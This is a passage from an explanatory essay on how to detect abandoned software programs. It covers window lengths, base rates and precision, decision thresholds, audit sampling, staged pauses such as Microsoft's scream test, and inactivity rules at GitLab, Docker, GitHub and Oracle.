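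Allowing for operators who return lowers the model's most confident figures the most. The model gave a weekly visitor that had been silent for three months a 99.9% chance of loss, but that figure rules out only chance as an explanation for the silence. Suppose that besides the 10% of operators who disappear each year, another 3% begin an absence of more than three months, such as parental leave, and later return. Almost every weekly visitor that has been silent that long is now in one of those two groups, so the chance of loss is about 0.1/0.13, or 77%. Longer silence will eventually separate the groups, but only once most such absences would have ended.

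If a team runs the program, one person's leave shouldn't cause a long silence, because somebody else should be covering. The detector should therefore count visits by anyone on the team.

Visit rates and loss rates may also be linked, although the basic Pareto/NBD model treats them as independent. *Estimating Individual Customer Lifetime Values with R* (2026) notes that users can relax this assumption. Calefato and colleagues found that developers who contributed more than their project's median had 61% lower odds of ever being gone for a year. If operators behave similarly, a rarely visited program has a higher loss rate than average and also gives less warning when the loss happens.

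### Systems that need less attention with age

A new program usually needs frequent repairs, but a mature one may need almost none. Suppose visits roughly halve each year, from 12 to six, three and one, and there are none in the fifth year. With 22 visits in the first four years, the constant-rate test gives *p* = 0.8²², or 0.007, which looks like strong evidence of loss. But if the decline simply continued, the expected number of visits in the fifth year would be 0.75, and there would be a 47% chance of none.

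Solow (1993), in *Inferring extinction in a declining population*, developed a test that allows for a declining sighting rate and applied it to the black-footed ferret. Allowing for the decline can change the result substantially. For the Caribbean monk seal, Smith and Solow had four sightings after 1915, the last in 1952. In 2011, after 59 years without a sighting, the constant-rate test gave *p* = 0.022, while the test allowing for a decline gave 0.17.

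Smith and Solow add that the seal's record contains no evidence of a decline before 1952, so the second figure rests on an assumption too. With software, a decline in visits can often be checked against other programs of the same kind whose operators are known to be present. If those programs also needed fewer visits as they aged, the decline is probably normal. Without that comparison, it could equally come from an operator losing interest.

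### Matching the window to the slowest job

A detector also has to decide how far back to look for activity by the program itself. This period can be set more exactly than the one for human activity, discussed above, because jobs run on schedules.

Suppose a job is due every *C* days, may start up to *j* days late, and takes *d* days to finish. In the worst case, the window opens just after a run has started on time, so that it doesn't contain the whole run. The next run may start as late as *C* + *j* and finish at *C* + *j* + *d*. A window at least that long will always contain one complete run, whenever the check happens. If the detector should also tolerate *k* skipped runs in a row, the rule becomes

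window ≥ (*k* + 1) × *C* + *j* + *d*

The table allows three days in total for lateness and running time.

| Schedule | Longest normal gap, in days | Window with no skipped runs | Window allowing one skipped run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Monthly | 31 | 34 | 65 |
| Quarterly | 92 | 95 | 187 |
| Yearly | 366 | 369 | 735 |

The few extra days matter for a job such as payroll that runs on the last working day of the month. It would have run on 28 June 2024 and then on 31 July, 33 days later. For about a day before the July run, the 32-day window that AWS recommends for monthly patterns would have contained no run.

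*C* should be the longest cycle that any program being examined could plausibly have. For a mixed set of business programs that is usually a year, since tax and annual accounts run yearly. Applying a 369-day window to every program would be slow, but a company can often avoid this by reading the schedules. An hourly cron job needs a window of only a few hours, and the long window can be kept for programs with unknown schedules. Within the window, the detector should check whether the program ran at all, rather than measure its average activity.

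It takes a longer window to tell that people have stopped visiting than to tell that a scheduled job of the same frequency has stopped running. If visits are random and average *v* per year, the chance of seeing none in *W* years is e^(−*vW*). Getting that below 5% requires *vW* to be at least 3, so the window must cover about three times the average gap between visits. For a yearly job that runs on time, 369 days is enough, but an operator who visits about once a year requires a window of three years. Many companies delete their login records long before that, and a detector can't treat the missing part of the record as silence.

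## What error rates a detector can be allowed

A detector will make some mistakes even with a well-chosen window. The error rate an organisation can accept depends on how rare abandoned programs are, because a small error rate still produces many wrong flags when there are very many healthy programs.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works through this problem for software that watches for break-ins. Its example is a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day, 20 of which contain traces of two attempted intrusions. If a detector catches all 20 and raises a false alarm on one in every 100,000 harmless records, it produces about ten false alarms a day, so two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it raises a false alarm on one in every 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real, and Axelsson thought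 nobody would care about them at that rate.

Axelsson had to assume these numbers, but measured ones can be worse. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts that the security team at an American supercomputing centre received between 2018 and 2022. About 0.01% were associated with successful attacks. The nine-member security team received at least 24,000 alerts a day, or more than 2,600 per person, although an automatic system dealt with some of them from 2020 onwards.

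About 49% of the alerts were "benign triggers", where a rule correctly matched an event that had a legitimate explanation. *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, reports that security analysts said most of their false alarms were benign triggers. A detector that flags silence in unattended automation makes the same kind of mistake when the silence has a legitimate explanation, so measuring the silence more precisely wouldn't help.

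Regular timing alone doesn't seem to separate real alerts from false ones well either. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested the idea that alerts arriving at regular intervals probably come from harmless automation such as cron jobs. They scored how well timing ranked real alerts above false ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best average across eight datasets was 0.57. A weighted combination of five clues, including timing, reached 0.92.

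### A million programs, 1% of them abandoned

Suppose a detector examines a million programs, 1% of which are abandoned. It catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the legitimate ones.

| | Flagged | Left alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Legitimate | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 58,500 flagged programs, 9,000 are abandoned, so the precision is 15%. A flag raises the chance that a program is abandoned from 1% to 15%, which is useful, but more than five out of six flagged programs are legitimate.

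If *b* is again the base rate, *r* is the share of abandoned programs that the detector catches, and *f* is its false-positive rate (the share of legitimate programs that it flags), then

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Catching more abandoned programs barely improves precision. A detector that caught all 10,000 would reach 17%. To reach 90% precision while still catching 9,000, a detector could make only about 1,000 false flags, which is a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, a fiftieth of the original rate.

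The next table shows how much this depends on the base rate. The detector catches 90% of abandoned programs throughout.

| Base rate | Precision if *f* is 5% | *f* needed for 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.1% |
| 35% | 91% | 5.4% |

The last row uses the base rate from Pleco's test at IBM. A detector that looks excellent in a neglected fleet could therefore be wrong about most of what it flags in a well-maintained one.

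Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. The detector in the example classifies 95% of programs correctly, but one that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight. They found that accuracy was still the most common measure in papers at two of the three machine-learning conferences they surveyed.

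A false-positive rate also needs a time period. If a detector checks every program once a week and each check has an independent 0.1% chance of a wrong flag, about 5% of legitimate programs will be wrongly flagged at least once in a year. In practice, the detector will probably flag the same hard-to-classify programs repeatedly, so the yearly figure should be lower. But a vendor who quotes 0.1% should say whether that is per check or per year.

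Checking each flag against a second kind of evidence can reduce false positives. If the second check cleared 98% of the wrongly flagged programs and kept 90% of the abandoned ones, the example would have 8,100 correct flags and 990 wrong ones left, a precision of 89%. The second check would clear far fewer of the wrongly flagged programs if it relied on much the same evidence as the first.

An easier way to reduce false alarms is to add an exception whenever somebody complains. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) examines nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of security detection rules. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them only 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exceptions were still in force after three years. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026)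 reports that overloaded analysts take similar shortcuts, including blanket rules that suppress alerts and leave blind spots.

Permanent exceptions are especially risky in a detector of abandoned programs. An exception for a payroll job is correct while the payroll team exists, but it will still hide the job after the team has gone. Each exception should therefore have an expiry date. It should also apply to one identified program rather than to a name. In SigmaHQ, an ordinary program could satisfy 64.1% of the exceptions based on file paths if it had the right filename.

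### What measured error rates would do

The rates in the example are invented, but iCSI's were measured in a test at IBM. If 472 of the 750 machines were really active, as assumed before, iCSI wrongly flagged 10% of the useful machines and caught about 178 of the 278 useless ones, or 64%. Among a million programs with a 1% base rate, the same rates would produce about 6,400 correct flags and 98,600 wrong ones. Precision would be about 6%, compared with 79% in IBM's data centres.

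Kim and colleagues' wording could also mean that 472 is the number of machines iCSI labelled active. In that case, iCSI wrongly flagged about 11% of useful machines and caught about 72% of useless ones. Its precision at a 1% base rate would still be about 6%.

Pleco's results in its own test change in the same way.

| Detector | Legitimate ones flagged | Useless ones caught | Precision in its own test | Precision at a 1% base rate |
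|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCSI | 10% | 64% | 79% | 6% |
| Pleco, all flags | 21% | 100% | 72% | 5% |
| Pleco, high-confidence flags only | 3% | 33% | 86% | 10% |

The 10% in the last row is very uncertain because it is based on a single wrong flag among the 33 productive machines that Shen and colleagues examined. The true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 16%. Even if the detector caught exactly 33% of useless machines, its precision could be anywhere from 2% to about 80%.

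Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved a general rule for moving a probability from one base rate to another. In terms of odds, it is

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

iCSI's flags had odds of 178 to 47 of being correct, or about 3.8. The base-rate odds fall from 278/472 to 1/99, which reduces 3.8 to 0.065, or a probability of 6%. Elkan's rule assumes that only the proportions change. Abandoned programs in the new fleet must look like the useless machines in the old one, and legitimate programs must look like the old useful machines.

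That assumption probably fails here. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) reports that a medical test developed where a disease is common typically catches a smaller share of cases when used where the disease is rare, but also gives fewer false alarms among healthy people. If iCSI flagged only 5% of legitimate programs and caught 50% of abandoned ones, its precision would be 9%.

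Other differences could lower the precision further. iCSI judges some machines by their logins, and its developers assumed that all users worked in American time zones. A fleet with more unattended automation, or with operators in Asia, could therefore produce more false positives. The test also measured whether machines were useful, not whether they had lost their operators, and it covered only one company's private cloud. The 6% precision is only a rough estimate. To keep its 79% precision while catching 64% of abandoned programs, iCSI would have to cut its false-positive rate from 10% to about 0.2%.

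### How sure to be before acting

A detector with 6% precision can still be useful if acting on a wrong flag costs very little. Let *p* be the probability that a program is abandoned, *F* the cost of acting on a legitimate program and *M* the cost of leaving an abandoned one alone. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *pM*. The two are equal when

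*p* = *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Above that probability, acting has the lower expected loss. Elkan derived a more general form of this threshold, and Sheng and Ling's *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive* gives this version, which assumes that correct decisions cause no loss.

Suppose missing an abandoned program costs $500 in wasted computing and security risk, while sending a notice to a legitimate operator wastes about $5 of that person's time. A notice then makes sense once the chance of abandonment reaches 5/505, or about 1%. If interrupting a legitimate program costs $10,000, interruption makes sense only once that chance reaches 10,000/10,500, or about 95%.

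A threshold can also be described as the number of false positives acceptable for each correct flag, as *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) does for medical predictions. Here that number is *M*/*F*. An organisation could send 100 unnecessary notices for every abandoned program it found and still break even, but it could make only one wrongful interruption for every 20 correct ones.

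For the 58,500 flags in the example, unnecessary notices would cost about $250,000, and removing the 9,000 abandoned programs would save $4.5 million. Interrupting everything flagged would cost $495 million for the same saving, so each action needs its own threshold. Medicine has used a similar arrangement for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives one threshold for ordering a test and another for treating a patient without further testing.

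The cost of a missed case, *M*, should include only the loss that the action would prevent. A notice saves nothing if nobody answers it and the program keeps running. If only one notice in five got an abandoned program removed, the average saving would be $100, and the threshold would rise from 1% to about 5%.

Elkan also warns against measuring different costs from different starting points. For example, an investigation that takes $100 of an administrator's time costs $100 even when the program is abandoned. Finding an abandoned program therefore gains $400 rather than $500, so the threshold is 100/(100 + 400), or 20%. Counting the $100 only when the program is legitimate would give 100/(100 + 500), or 17%.

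The formula works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 30% of programs given a 30% chance of abandonment are abandoned. Elkan notes that methods that treat signals as independent usually rank cases well but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. The scheduled-job example in the section on human signals had this problem, since allowing for overlap between signals lowered its probability from 75% to about 29%.

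A company can instead try different thresholds on past cases and keep the one with the lowest total cost. Sheng and Ling found that this gave lower costs than the formula on nine of twelve datasets. However, the rarest class in any of those datasets made up 6% of the cases. If only 1% of programs are abandoned, the company would need to audit thousands of them to find enough abandoned ones to choose a threshold this way.

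All of this assumes that an organisation can act on every program above the threshold. Flores and colleagues distinguish such independent decisions from those made under a fixed quota. If a team can investigate only 500 programs a month, it should choose the 500 where investigation would save the most. Each additional notice can also do more harm than the last, because somebody who has received 20 unnecessary notices may ignore the next one, even if it concerns a job that will stop unless they reply.

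### Programs that could do serious harm

Missing some abandoned programs would cost far more than $500. A forgotten job with an administrator's password could let an intruder into the whole network. The table compares a miss that costs $500 with one that costs $50,000, assuming each action would prevent the whole loss.

| Action | Cost if the program is legitimate | Threshold for a $500 miss | Threshold for a $50,000 miss |
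|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | $5 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Short pause | $500 | 50% | 1% |
| Long interruption | $10,000 | 95% | 17% |

The last column supports acting early. If each miss cost $50,000, waiting for 95% certainty would be a mistake. Elkan makes the same argument about card fraud, where a bank can rationally refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate.

The objection is that a company would interrupt far more legitimate programs than abandoned ones. Suppose it interrupts 600 dangerous-looking programs, each with a one-in-six chance of being abandoned. It prevents $5 million in losses from 100 abandoned programs and causes $5 million in damage to 500 legitimate ones. The company breaks even under the formula, but the formula totals the costs without accounting for who pays them, and here the operators of the 500 legitimate programs, some of whom may be customers, pay for the interruptions.

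Pausing the same 600 programs would cost the legitimate operators only $250,000, and would prevent the same losses if pausing removed the danger. Reversible action is therefore usually the better way to act early. The supercomputing centre's automatic system similarly blocks suspicious network addresses in real time, and an administrator can lift a block later.

The threshold also depends on how soon the harm would occur. If the $50,000 is the expected loss over a year, waiting one more week for an operator to reply risks only about $960. The threshold for starting a long interruption now instead of waiting that week then rises from 17% to 91% (10,000/10,960). But if somebody is already misusing the program, a week is far too long to wait. In one attack on the supercomputing centre, the intruder got into a server through a misconfigured database at 3:42 a.m. and downloaded files to it two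 minutes later.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a middle way between responding to every signal, which is expensive when intruders are rare, and ignoring signals, which makes the detector useless. For abandoned programs, a sensible version would be to wait for a reply if the only danger is that the program still holds a password, and to act at once if there is evidence that somebody is using that password.

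### Measuring the error rates

Auditing a random sample of flagged programs is enough to estimate precision. In the million-program example, a sample of 400 flags would estimate precision at 15%, plus or minus about 3.5 percentage points. Because nearly all the programs are legitimate, the same sample would also put the false-positive rate at roughly 4.8% to 5.2%.

Checking only the programs a detector flags doesn't reveal how many abandoned ones it missed. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that when doctors confirm only the positive results, a test appears to catch a larger share of cases than it does. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an example with 500 patients screened for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy,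 which finds cancer in five.

Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But each biopsy in the normal group represents ten patients, so the five cases there suggest about 50 in the whole group. The 50 cases in the abnormal group suggest about 67. If the patients who had biopsies were typical of their groups, the scan would have caught about 67 of 117 cases, or 57%. They may not be typical, since doctors probably choose patients with worrying symptoms. A company can avoid this problem by checking a random sample of unflagged programs.

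Missed cases are so rare that an audit can't easily estimate their number. The detector in the example missed 1,000 abandoned programs among 941,500 unflagged ones, so an audit of 1,000 unflagged programs would find about one. If it found exactly one, the 95% interval for the total number missed would run from about 24 to 5,200, and the detector could have caught anywhere from 63% to more than 99% of abandoned programs.

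Statistical corrections can't make up for missing cases, as the title of the cancer-screening study suggests. Uetz and colleagues left out one set of about 130,000 alerts because only two came from attacks, which would have made the results unstable. At the supercomputing centre, Yang, Chen and colleagues could compare alerts with investigators' reports on 11 successful attacks. The network alerts could have detected seven of them, or 64%, but with so few attacks the 95% interval runs from about 31% to 89%.

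The centre's reports are still useful because they came from separate investigations and could reveal attacks that the alerts had missed. A company can collect similar evidence whenever a billing review or a security incident finds an abandoned program. These cases aren't a random sample, so they can't give a reliable error rate, but they can show what kinds of program the detector misses.

An auditor with limited time can do better by checking a larger share of the unflagged programs that came close to the detector's threshold, where missed cases are probably more common. If the auditor checks one in ten of those and one in 1,000 of the rest, each missed case found in the first group counts as ten and each one in the second counts as 1,000. This usually gives a more precise estimate of the total number of missed cases, but a single case found in the second group can still change it a lot.

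Showing that a detector has a low false-positive rate also takes a large test. If a detector wrongly flags none of *n* randomly chosen legitimate programs, the 95% upper limit for its false-positive rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 legitimate programs with no false positives. Pleco's test had 33 useful machines and iCSI's had about 472, so even error-free results could only have shown that their rates were below about 9% and 0.6%, respectively.

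Auditors make mistakes too, and these matter most when abandoned programs are rare. In the Pleco study, the owners at first called one of the 33 productive machines useless. If auditors made that mistake at the same rate, checking 1,000 unflagged programs would produce about 30 apparent missed cases, only about one of them real. A second person should investigate every apparent missed case before anyone counts it in the detector's error rate.

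## Checking a suspected case without stopping useful work

When abandoned programs are rare, many of the programs a detector flags will be legitimate, so an administrator needs a way to check them that does little harm to the ones still in use. The safest order starts with steps that can't break anything and leaves the irreversible one until last:

1. Look up the operator and everything that depends on the program.
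2. Send notice to more than one contact.
3. Offer the program to a new operator.
4. Restrict what the program can do.
5. Pause it, with its state saved.
6. Delete it.

The check can end at any step. A notice comes before a long interruption because, as the previous section showed, a notice is worth sending when the chance of abandonment is only about 1%, while a long interruption is justified only at about 95%.

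### Finding somebody to ask

The lookup changes nothing and needs very little help from anyone. AWS's *Best practices for retiring applications before decommissioning infrastructure* (2025) recommends recording an application's dependencies, confirming that its owner information is current, and using network monitoring to find systems that still communicate with it. The monitoring must be done while the program is still running, because a stopped machine has no live connections to record. The administrator should also look up when the program will next run, because pausing a job that isn't due to run reveals very little.

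The records can't prove whether anyone accepts responsibility for a program, because they may name someone who doesn't or omit someone who does. If another program depends on the suspected one, stopping the suspected one will break something, but the dependent program may be forgotten too. Finding no dependents shows only that none left a trace in the records or connected during the monitoring.

AWS lists four groups to notify: application owners, business users, teams that manage dependent applications, and operational teams. Writing to several of them helps most if the messages reach different people, since three addresses that all forward to the same departed engineer are no better than one. If each of three contacts had an independent 60% chance of replying, the chance that none replied would be only about 6%.

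A reply of "not mine" rules out one candidate. If the program's author replies "delete it", the people who read its output may still want it. "We need it" shows that somebody is there, but it's weaker evidence that the program is useful. Microsoft's *Managing resource efficiency in Azure and on-premises datacenters* (2015) reports that owners typically answer this way when asked about a server, and that some of them are hoarding. It helps to ask what would go wrong if the program missed its next run, and who would notice. As with failure alerts, silence means little unless the notice reached somebody who still works there.

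If nobody claims the program, the administrator can offer it to a team that might want it, much as Google's recommender suggests new owners for busy projects. A team that accepts becomes the operator, but it may have accepted without checking whether anyone still needs the program. If every team declines, nobody wants to maintain the program, but it may still have users. The people who read a report every morning usually aren't the people who could repair the script behind it. When a program has users but no willing operator, a manager should assign one, and the check should stop there.

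### Restricting and pausing

Restricting a program means taking away some of what it can do while leaving it running. It's best to start with permissions it hasn't used in at least one full cycle of its schedule, such as permission to delete records from a database it only reads. Removing these makes the program less dangerous if it turns out to be abandoned, and shouldn't disrupt a legitimate operator's work. Moving a doubtful machine to a smaller size, as iCSI suggests, is also a mild restriction. Blocking one part of a job that changes data as it goes is riskier, because a pipeline that can mark orders as processed but can't save the results may lose those results.

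An error after a restriction proves that the program tried to do something the restriction blocked, but not that anyone wants the result. An automatic alarm doesn't prove that either, because a monitoring rule can outlast the team that wrote it. A complaint from a person is much better evidence. If there are no errors, the administrator should check that the program has run since the restriction began.

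A pause stops the program but keeps everything needed to start it again, including its disk, settings, schedule, permissions and any tasks waiting in its queue. AWS advises removing scheduled jobs when shutting an application down, so that they don't relaunch it. For a pause, it's better to disable the schedule and keep a copy. Before the pause, the administrator should also test the saved state by restoring it on a spare machine. Basic versions of cron don't run missed jobs later, so somebody may have to start them by hand.

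AWS's list for retiring an application includes disconnecting it from monitoring. That step should wait until deletion, because the operator may learn of the pause from an alarm about a missed run.

Disconnecting the network cable is a quick way to pause a machine. In an article for the software company Red Hat, a system administrator describes a 30-day process used at two employers. It began with notifications, continued with two weeks off the network, and ended with a shutdown. The administrator calls the process effective but has had to reverse some of these removals. Disconnection is easy to undo, but scheduled jobs will still start while the machine is offline and may fail partway through.

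### Microsoft's scream test

Administrators call this kind of pause a "scream test", in which they switch something off and see who objects. Microsoft's *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management* (2025) describes how the company used the test before moving its own systems to the cloud, because its engineers didn't always know who owned a server. They expected to find a small number of unused machines, but about 15% of all machines were unused.

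Microsoft's 2015 account describes a more gradual version, with four stages that usually lasted a week each:

1. A message at login asks the user to contact the IT department.
2. The server restarts every four hours.
3. The IT department disables all services, which makes the server unusable.
4. The IT department asks for permission to decommission the server.

Staff could start or reverse a stage quickly by dragging the server into a different group in the company's directory. In seven months, 15,000 servers went through the process, and somebody responded about 98% of them within 30 days. Microsoft decommissioned 7,000 servers. If all of those were among the 15,000, at least 6,700 of them had drawn a response, because only about 300 servers drew none. Nearly all the removed servers would then have been unwanted but owned, rather than abandoned.

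The 98% is encouraging, but Microsoft doesn't break it down by stage, so readers can't tell how many people answered the polite message and how many responded only after their server stopped working.

The first two stages are also poor tests of unattended automation. A login message goes unseen if nobody logs in to the server. If the restarts are exactly four hours apart, they happen at the same times every day, so a ten-minute nightly job has about a 4% chance of overlapping with one. A job that overlaps fails every night, and any other job runs normally. For most such jobs, nothing goes wrong until the third week.

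### What a quiet pause proves

Even a complete shutdown won't prompt complaints about a missed run if no run was due during it. If a job runs every *C* days and a pause of *L* days starts at a random time, the chance that the pause includes a run is *L*/*C*, up to a maximum of 1. For a 14-day pause and a quarterly job, that is 14/91, or about 15%.

The table shows how much two weeks without a complaint should change an administrator's estimate of the chance that a job is abandoned. It assumes a 50% chance of abandonment at the start and a 90% chance that somebody complains in time if a legitimate job misses a run. The last column uses the formula from the first section, where *s* is the chance that a legitimate job draws no complaint.

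| Schedule | Chance that a 14-day pause includes a run | Chance of abandonment after no complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly or weekly | 100% | 91% |
| Monthly | 46% | 63% |
| Quarterly | 15% | 54% |
| Yearly | 4% | 51% |

Pausing a quarterly or yearly job provides almost no evidence unless the pause includes a scheduled run and lasts long enough afterward for somebody to notice the missing output.

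Timing the pause doesn't help with a disaster-recovery system, because people may not miss it until they need it. If a company needs its standby site once in 20 years, a 14-day pause has about a 0.2% chance of coinciding with that need, and the complaint would arrive during an emergency. Backups and security monitors have a similar problem, because a monitor with nothing to report looks the same as one that is switched off. Microsoft had an exception process for disaster-recovery servers and inactive cluster nodes. A planned recovery exercise is a much better test for systems like these.

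Microsoft also found machines that people needed for only a few days a month or at busy times of the year, and set them to run only then. It now calls the scream test crude and reviews its machines every six months, asking who still uses them. Asking whether a machine is still needed can protect a yearly job that may not be due to run during a two-week pause.

### Deleting last

Before deleting anything, the administrator should withdraw the program's passwords and permissions, which removes most of the security risk. The administrator can then keep the saved copy, which usually costs much less than running the machine, until every plausible run date has passed and people have had time to complain. For a program with an unknown schedule, that means a little over a year. If nobody has complained by then, that is fairly strong evidence that the program is abandoned, except for emergency systems.

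According to UW–Madison's *Deletion of Inactive Projects* (2024), the university must keep projects on its software-hosting server for at least five years after their last activity.

### When services act on inactivity

Online services make the same decision for very large numbers of users, usually knowing less about who depends on what. Storing a free user's unneeded files costs the service money, while wrongly deleting files mostly hurts the user, so the service has less reason to be careful than the user would like. GitLab and Docker both planned to delete inactive work and backed down. GitHub and Oracle still enforce rules that mainly stop programs, which users can often restart.

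GitLab, a software hosting service like GitHub, planned in 2022 to delete free users' projects after a year of inactivity, starting that September, according to Computing's *GitLab reverses its decision to delete dormant projects* (2022). TechRadar's *GitLab could soon bin your old, unloved projects* (2022) reported that a single comment, commit or issue would renew a project for another year. GitLab hoped to save up to $1 million a year, according to a report in The Register quoted by Slashdot.

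Developers objected as soon as the plan leaked. Sam Guichelaar said it would affect 92% of their projects, according to TechRadar's *GitLab won't delete your old, unloved projects after all* (2022). In a comment on Halpern's *GitLab will be deleting dormant projects* (2022), Vincent Cicirello pointed out that some projects may be dormant "because they just work" and still have many users. The rule measured edits and discussion, so it would not have counted those users.

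GitLab dropped its plan to delete free users' inactive projects before the start date, so these were only potential false positives. It said it would move unused projects to slower storage instead. Its chief executive, Sid Sijbrandij, said they would stay visible to everyone, according to It's FOSS's *GitLab Backtracks on Deleting Inactive Projects by Free Users* (2022). The leak had served as advance notice, drawing complaints while GitLab could still change the plan.

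GitLab still reserves the right to delete inactive accounts and projects after a warning by email, according to its terms as reproduced by Dr_Jeff (2026) in *The service suspends your account after inactivity*. According to GitLab's *Dormant project deletion*, organisations that run GitLab's software themselves can also switch on automatic deletion, which warns a project's maintainers first.

The University of Wisconsin–Madison began using this option in 2026 for projects inactive for more than eight years. Its *Automated deletion of unneeded projects* describes a two-month grace period in which any action in a project cancels its deletion. Users can also ask for exemptions. Eight years is long enough to protect nearly all seasonal work, but most of the projects are in the personal spaces of former students and staff, some of whom may never see the warning.

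**Docker Hub** stores container images, which package a program with what it needs to run. In August 2020, its operator, Docker, announced that from 1 November it would delete images in free accounts that nobody had uploaded or downloaded for six months. Docker (2020) said that inactive images in free accounts took up 4.5 of its 15 petabytes of storage. Paid accounts were exempt. Docker planned to add email warnings and a way to restore deleted images.

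This rule was better than GitLab's because it counted downloads, so a finished tool with regular users would have survived without any edits. It could still have applied to an image that people needed only once a year. StarlingX, an open-source project, found that the rule applied to its free account. Little (2020), in *Important*, told the project's other developers that the risk wasn't terribly high but suggested considering a paid plan "as insurance".

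In October, Docker (2020) paused the plan until mid-2021, after users said they couldn't see which images the rule would affect and lacked the tools to manage them. DevClass (2020) reported the new date as 1 November 2021. While ending a free plan for teams, Docker (2023) said public images would disappear only if their maintainers deleted them. Docker (2025) indefinitely postponed storage charges and promised six months' notice of any charge, along with better tools for managing images.

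GitHub still disables scheduled workflows in public repositories after 60 days without repository activity, and it disables them by default in forks, which are copies of other people's repositories. The maintainer who wrote *Prevent scheduled GitHub Actions from becoming disabled* ran nightly checks on several packages for the Julia programming language. Some went months without maintenance, but other people's software still used them. Disabling the checks doesn't break the packages, and the maintainer can switch the checks back on, but a new fault could go unnoticed in the meantime.

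Oracle gives free users of its cloud small virtual machines and reclaims those it considers idle. As of June 2026, a machine may count as idle if, over seven days, its 95th-percentile processor use and its network use are both below 20%, according to a copy of Oracle's documentation in ndsipa_pomu's *Oracle Cloud halving always free resources on the 15th June*. For one type of machine, memory use must also be below 20%.

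Like Azure's 95% test, the processor condition misses short jobs, so the nightly report from the first section could lose its machine even though people read the report every morning.

In early 2023, Oracle emailed customers a week before it planned to stop their idle machines, according to the notice in *Compute instance idle?* (2023). It also sent reminders, one of which appears in *Reclamation of Idle Compute Instances* (2023). Customers could avoid the stop by switching to a paid account. Otherwise, they could restart a stopped machine only if the same type was still available in their region, so they might not be able to reverse the stop.

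Users still reported wrongful stops. *OCI wants to reclaim my idle Always Free instances* describes two machines that ran 24 hours a day. Oracle stopped them after one warning and sent another warning about three months later. A machine can run all day and still meet Oracle's definition of idle, so Oracle may have applied its own rule correctly. *OCI has reclaimed idle (NOT!) Always Free compute resources* is a more serious complaint, because the user was working on the machines when they stopped and said their processor use was above the limit, which was 10% at the time. But the user may have been looking at peak use rather than the 95th percentile.

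Oracle has since made the rule stricter. newcool1230 noted in *Has anyone noticed that oracle keeps changing the idle requirements* that the processor limit had risen from 10% to 15% and then 20%. Oracle's *OCI Cloud Free Tier FAQ* also warns that accounts left idle for 30 days "may be deemed abandoned", which can lead to suspension or termination. Some monthly jobs go longer than 30 days between runs.

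A change in machine size can also change the result. Oracle halved one of its free allowances in June 2026 without announcing it, and some users found out when their machines shut down, according to InfoQ's *Oracle Quietly Halves Free Tier Ampere A1 Compute Limits* (2026). A program that used 12% of the old machine's processor would use about 24% of a processor half the size, so the same work could now pass the processor test.

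### Artificial activity

Rules like these give legitimate users a reason to create activity only to satisfy them. The Julia maintainer wanted to know what GitHub would count as activity, and GitLab encourages people in its terms to use their accounts occasionally so that they don't look inactive. The users are behaving reasonably, since a little pointless activity is less trouble than losing a program they need.

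A rule that flags silent programs can at first seem to become more accurate when operators of legitimate programs start creating artificial activity. Suppose 100 of 1,000 quiet programs are abandoned. If operators do this for 450 of the legitimate ones, 550 programs still look silent, and the share of silent-looking programs that are abandoned rises from 10% to 18%.

Automated activity, such as the empty commits some developers make on GitHub, can continue after the operator has left. If 45 of those 450 programs are eventually abandoned, the detector will miss all 45. Artificial activity can also use some of the storage or computing that the service was trying to save.

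Giving operators an honest way to keep a quiet program would remove much of the incentive. They could declare that the program is meant to be quiet, say when it should next run, and renew the declaration once a year. A person should have to renew it, or the declaration will become another automatic signal.

### A quarterly tax pipeline

Suppose a company has a pipeline that runs at 3 a.m. on the 5th of January, April, July and October. It adds up the previous quarter's sales and saves a file for the sales-tax return, which is due at the end of the month. The engineer who wrote it left in February. In mid-May, a detector flags the pipeline because its listed owner has left and nobody has logged in for a year.

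The administrator looks up the schedule, which shows that five weeks without a run is normal and that the next run is due on 5 July. The finance department pays for the machine. The pipeline reads the sales database and writes to a shared folder. The folder's access log goes back only 30 days, so it can't show whether anyone opened the April file when it appeared. The administrator starts keeping the log for a year.

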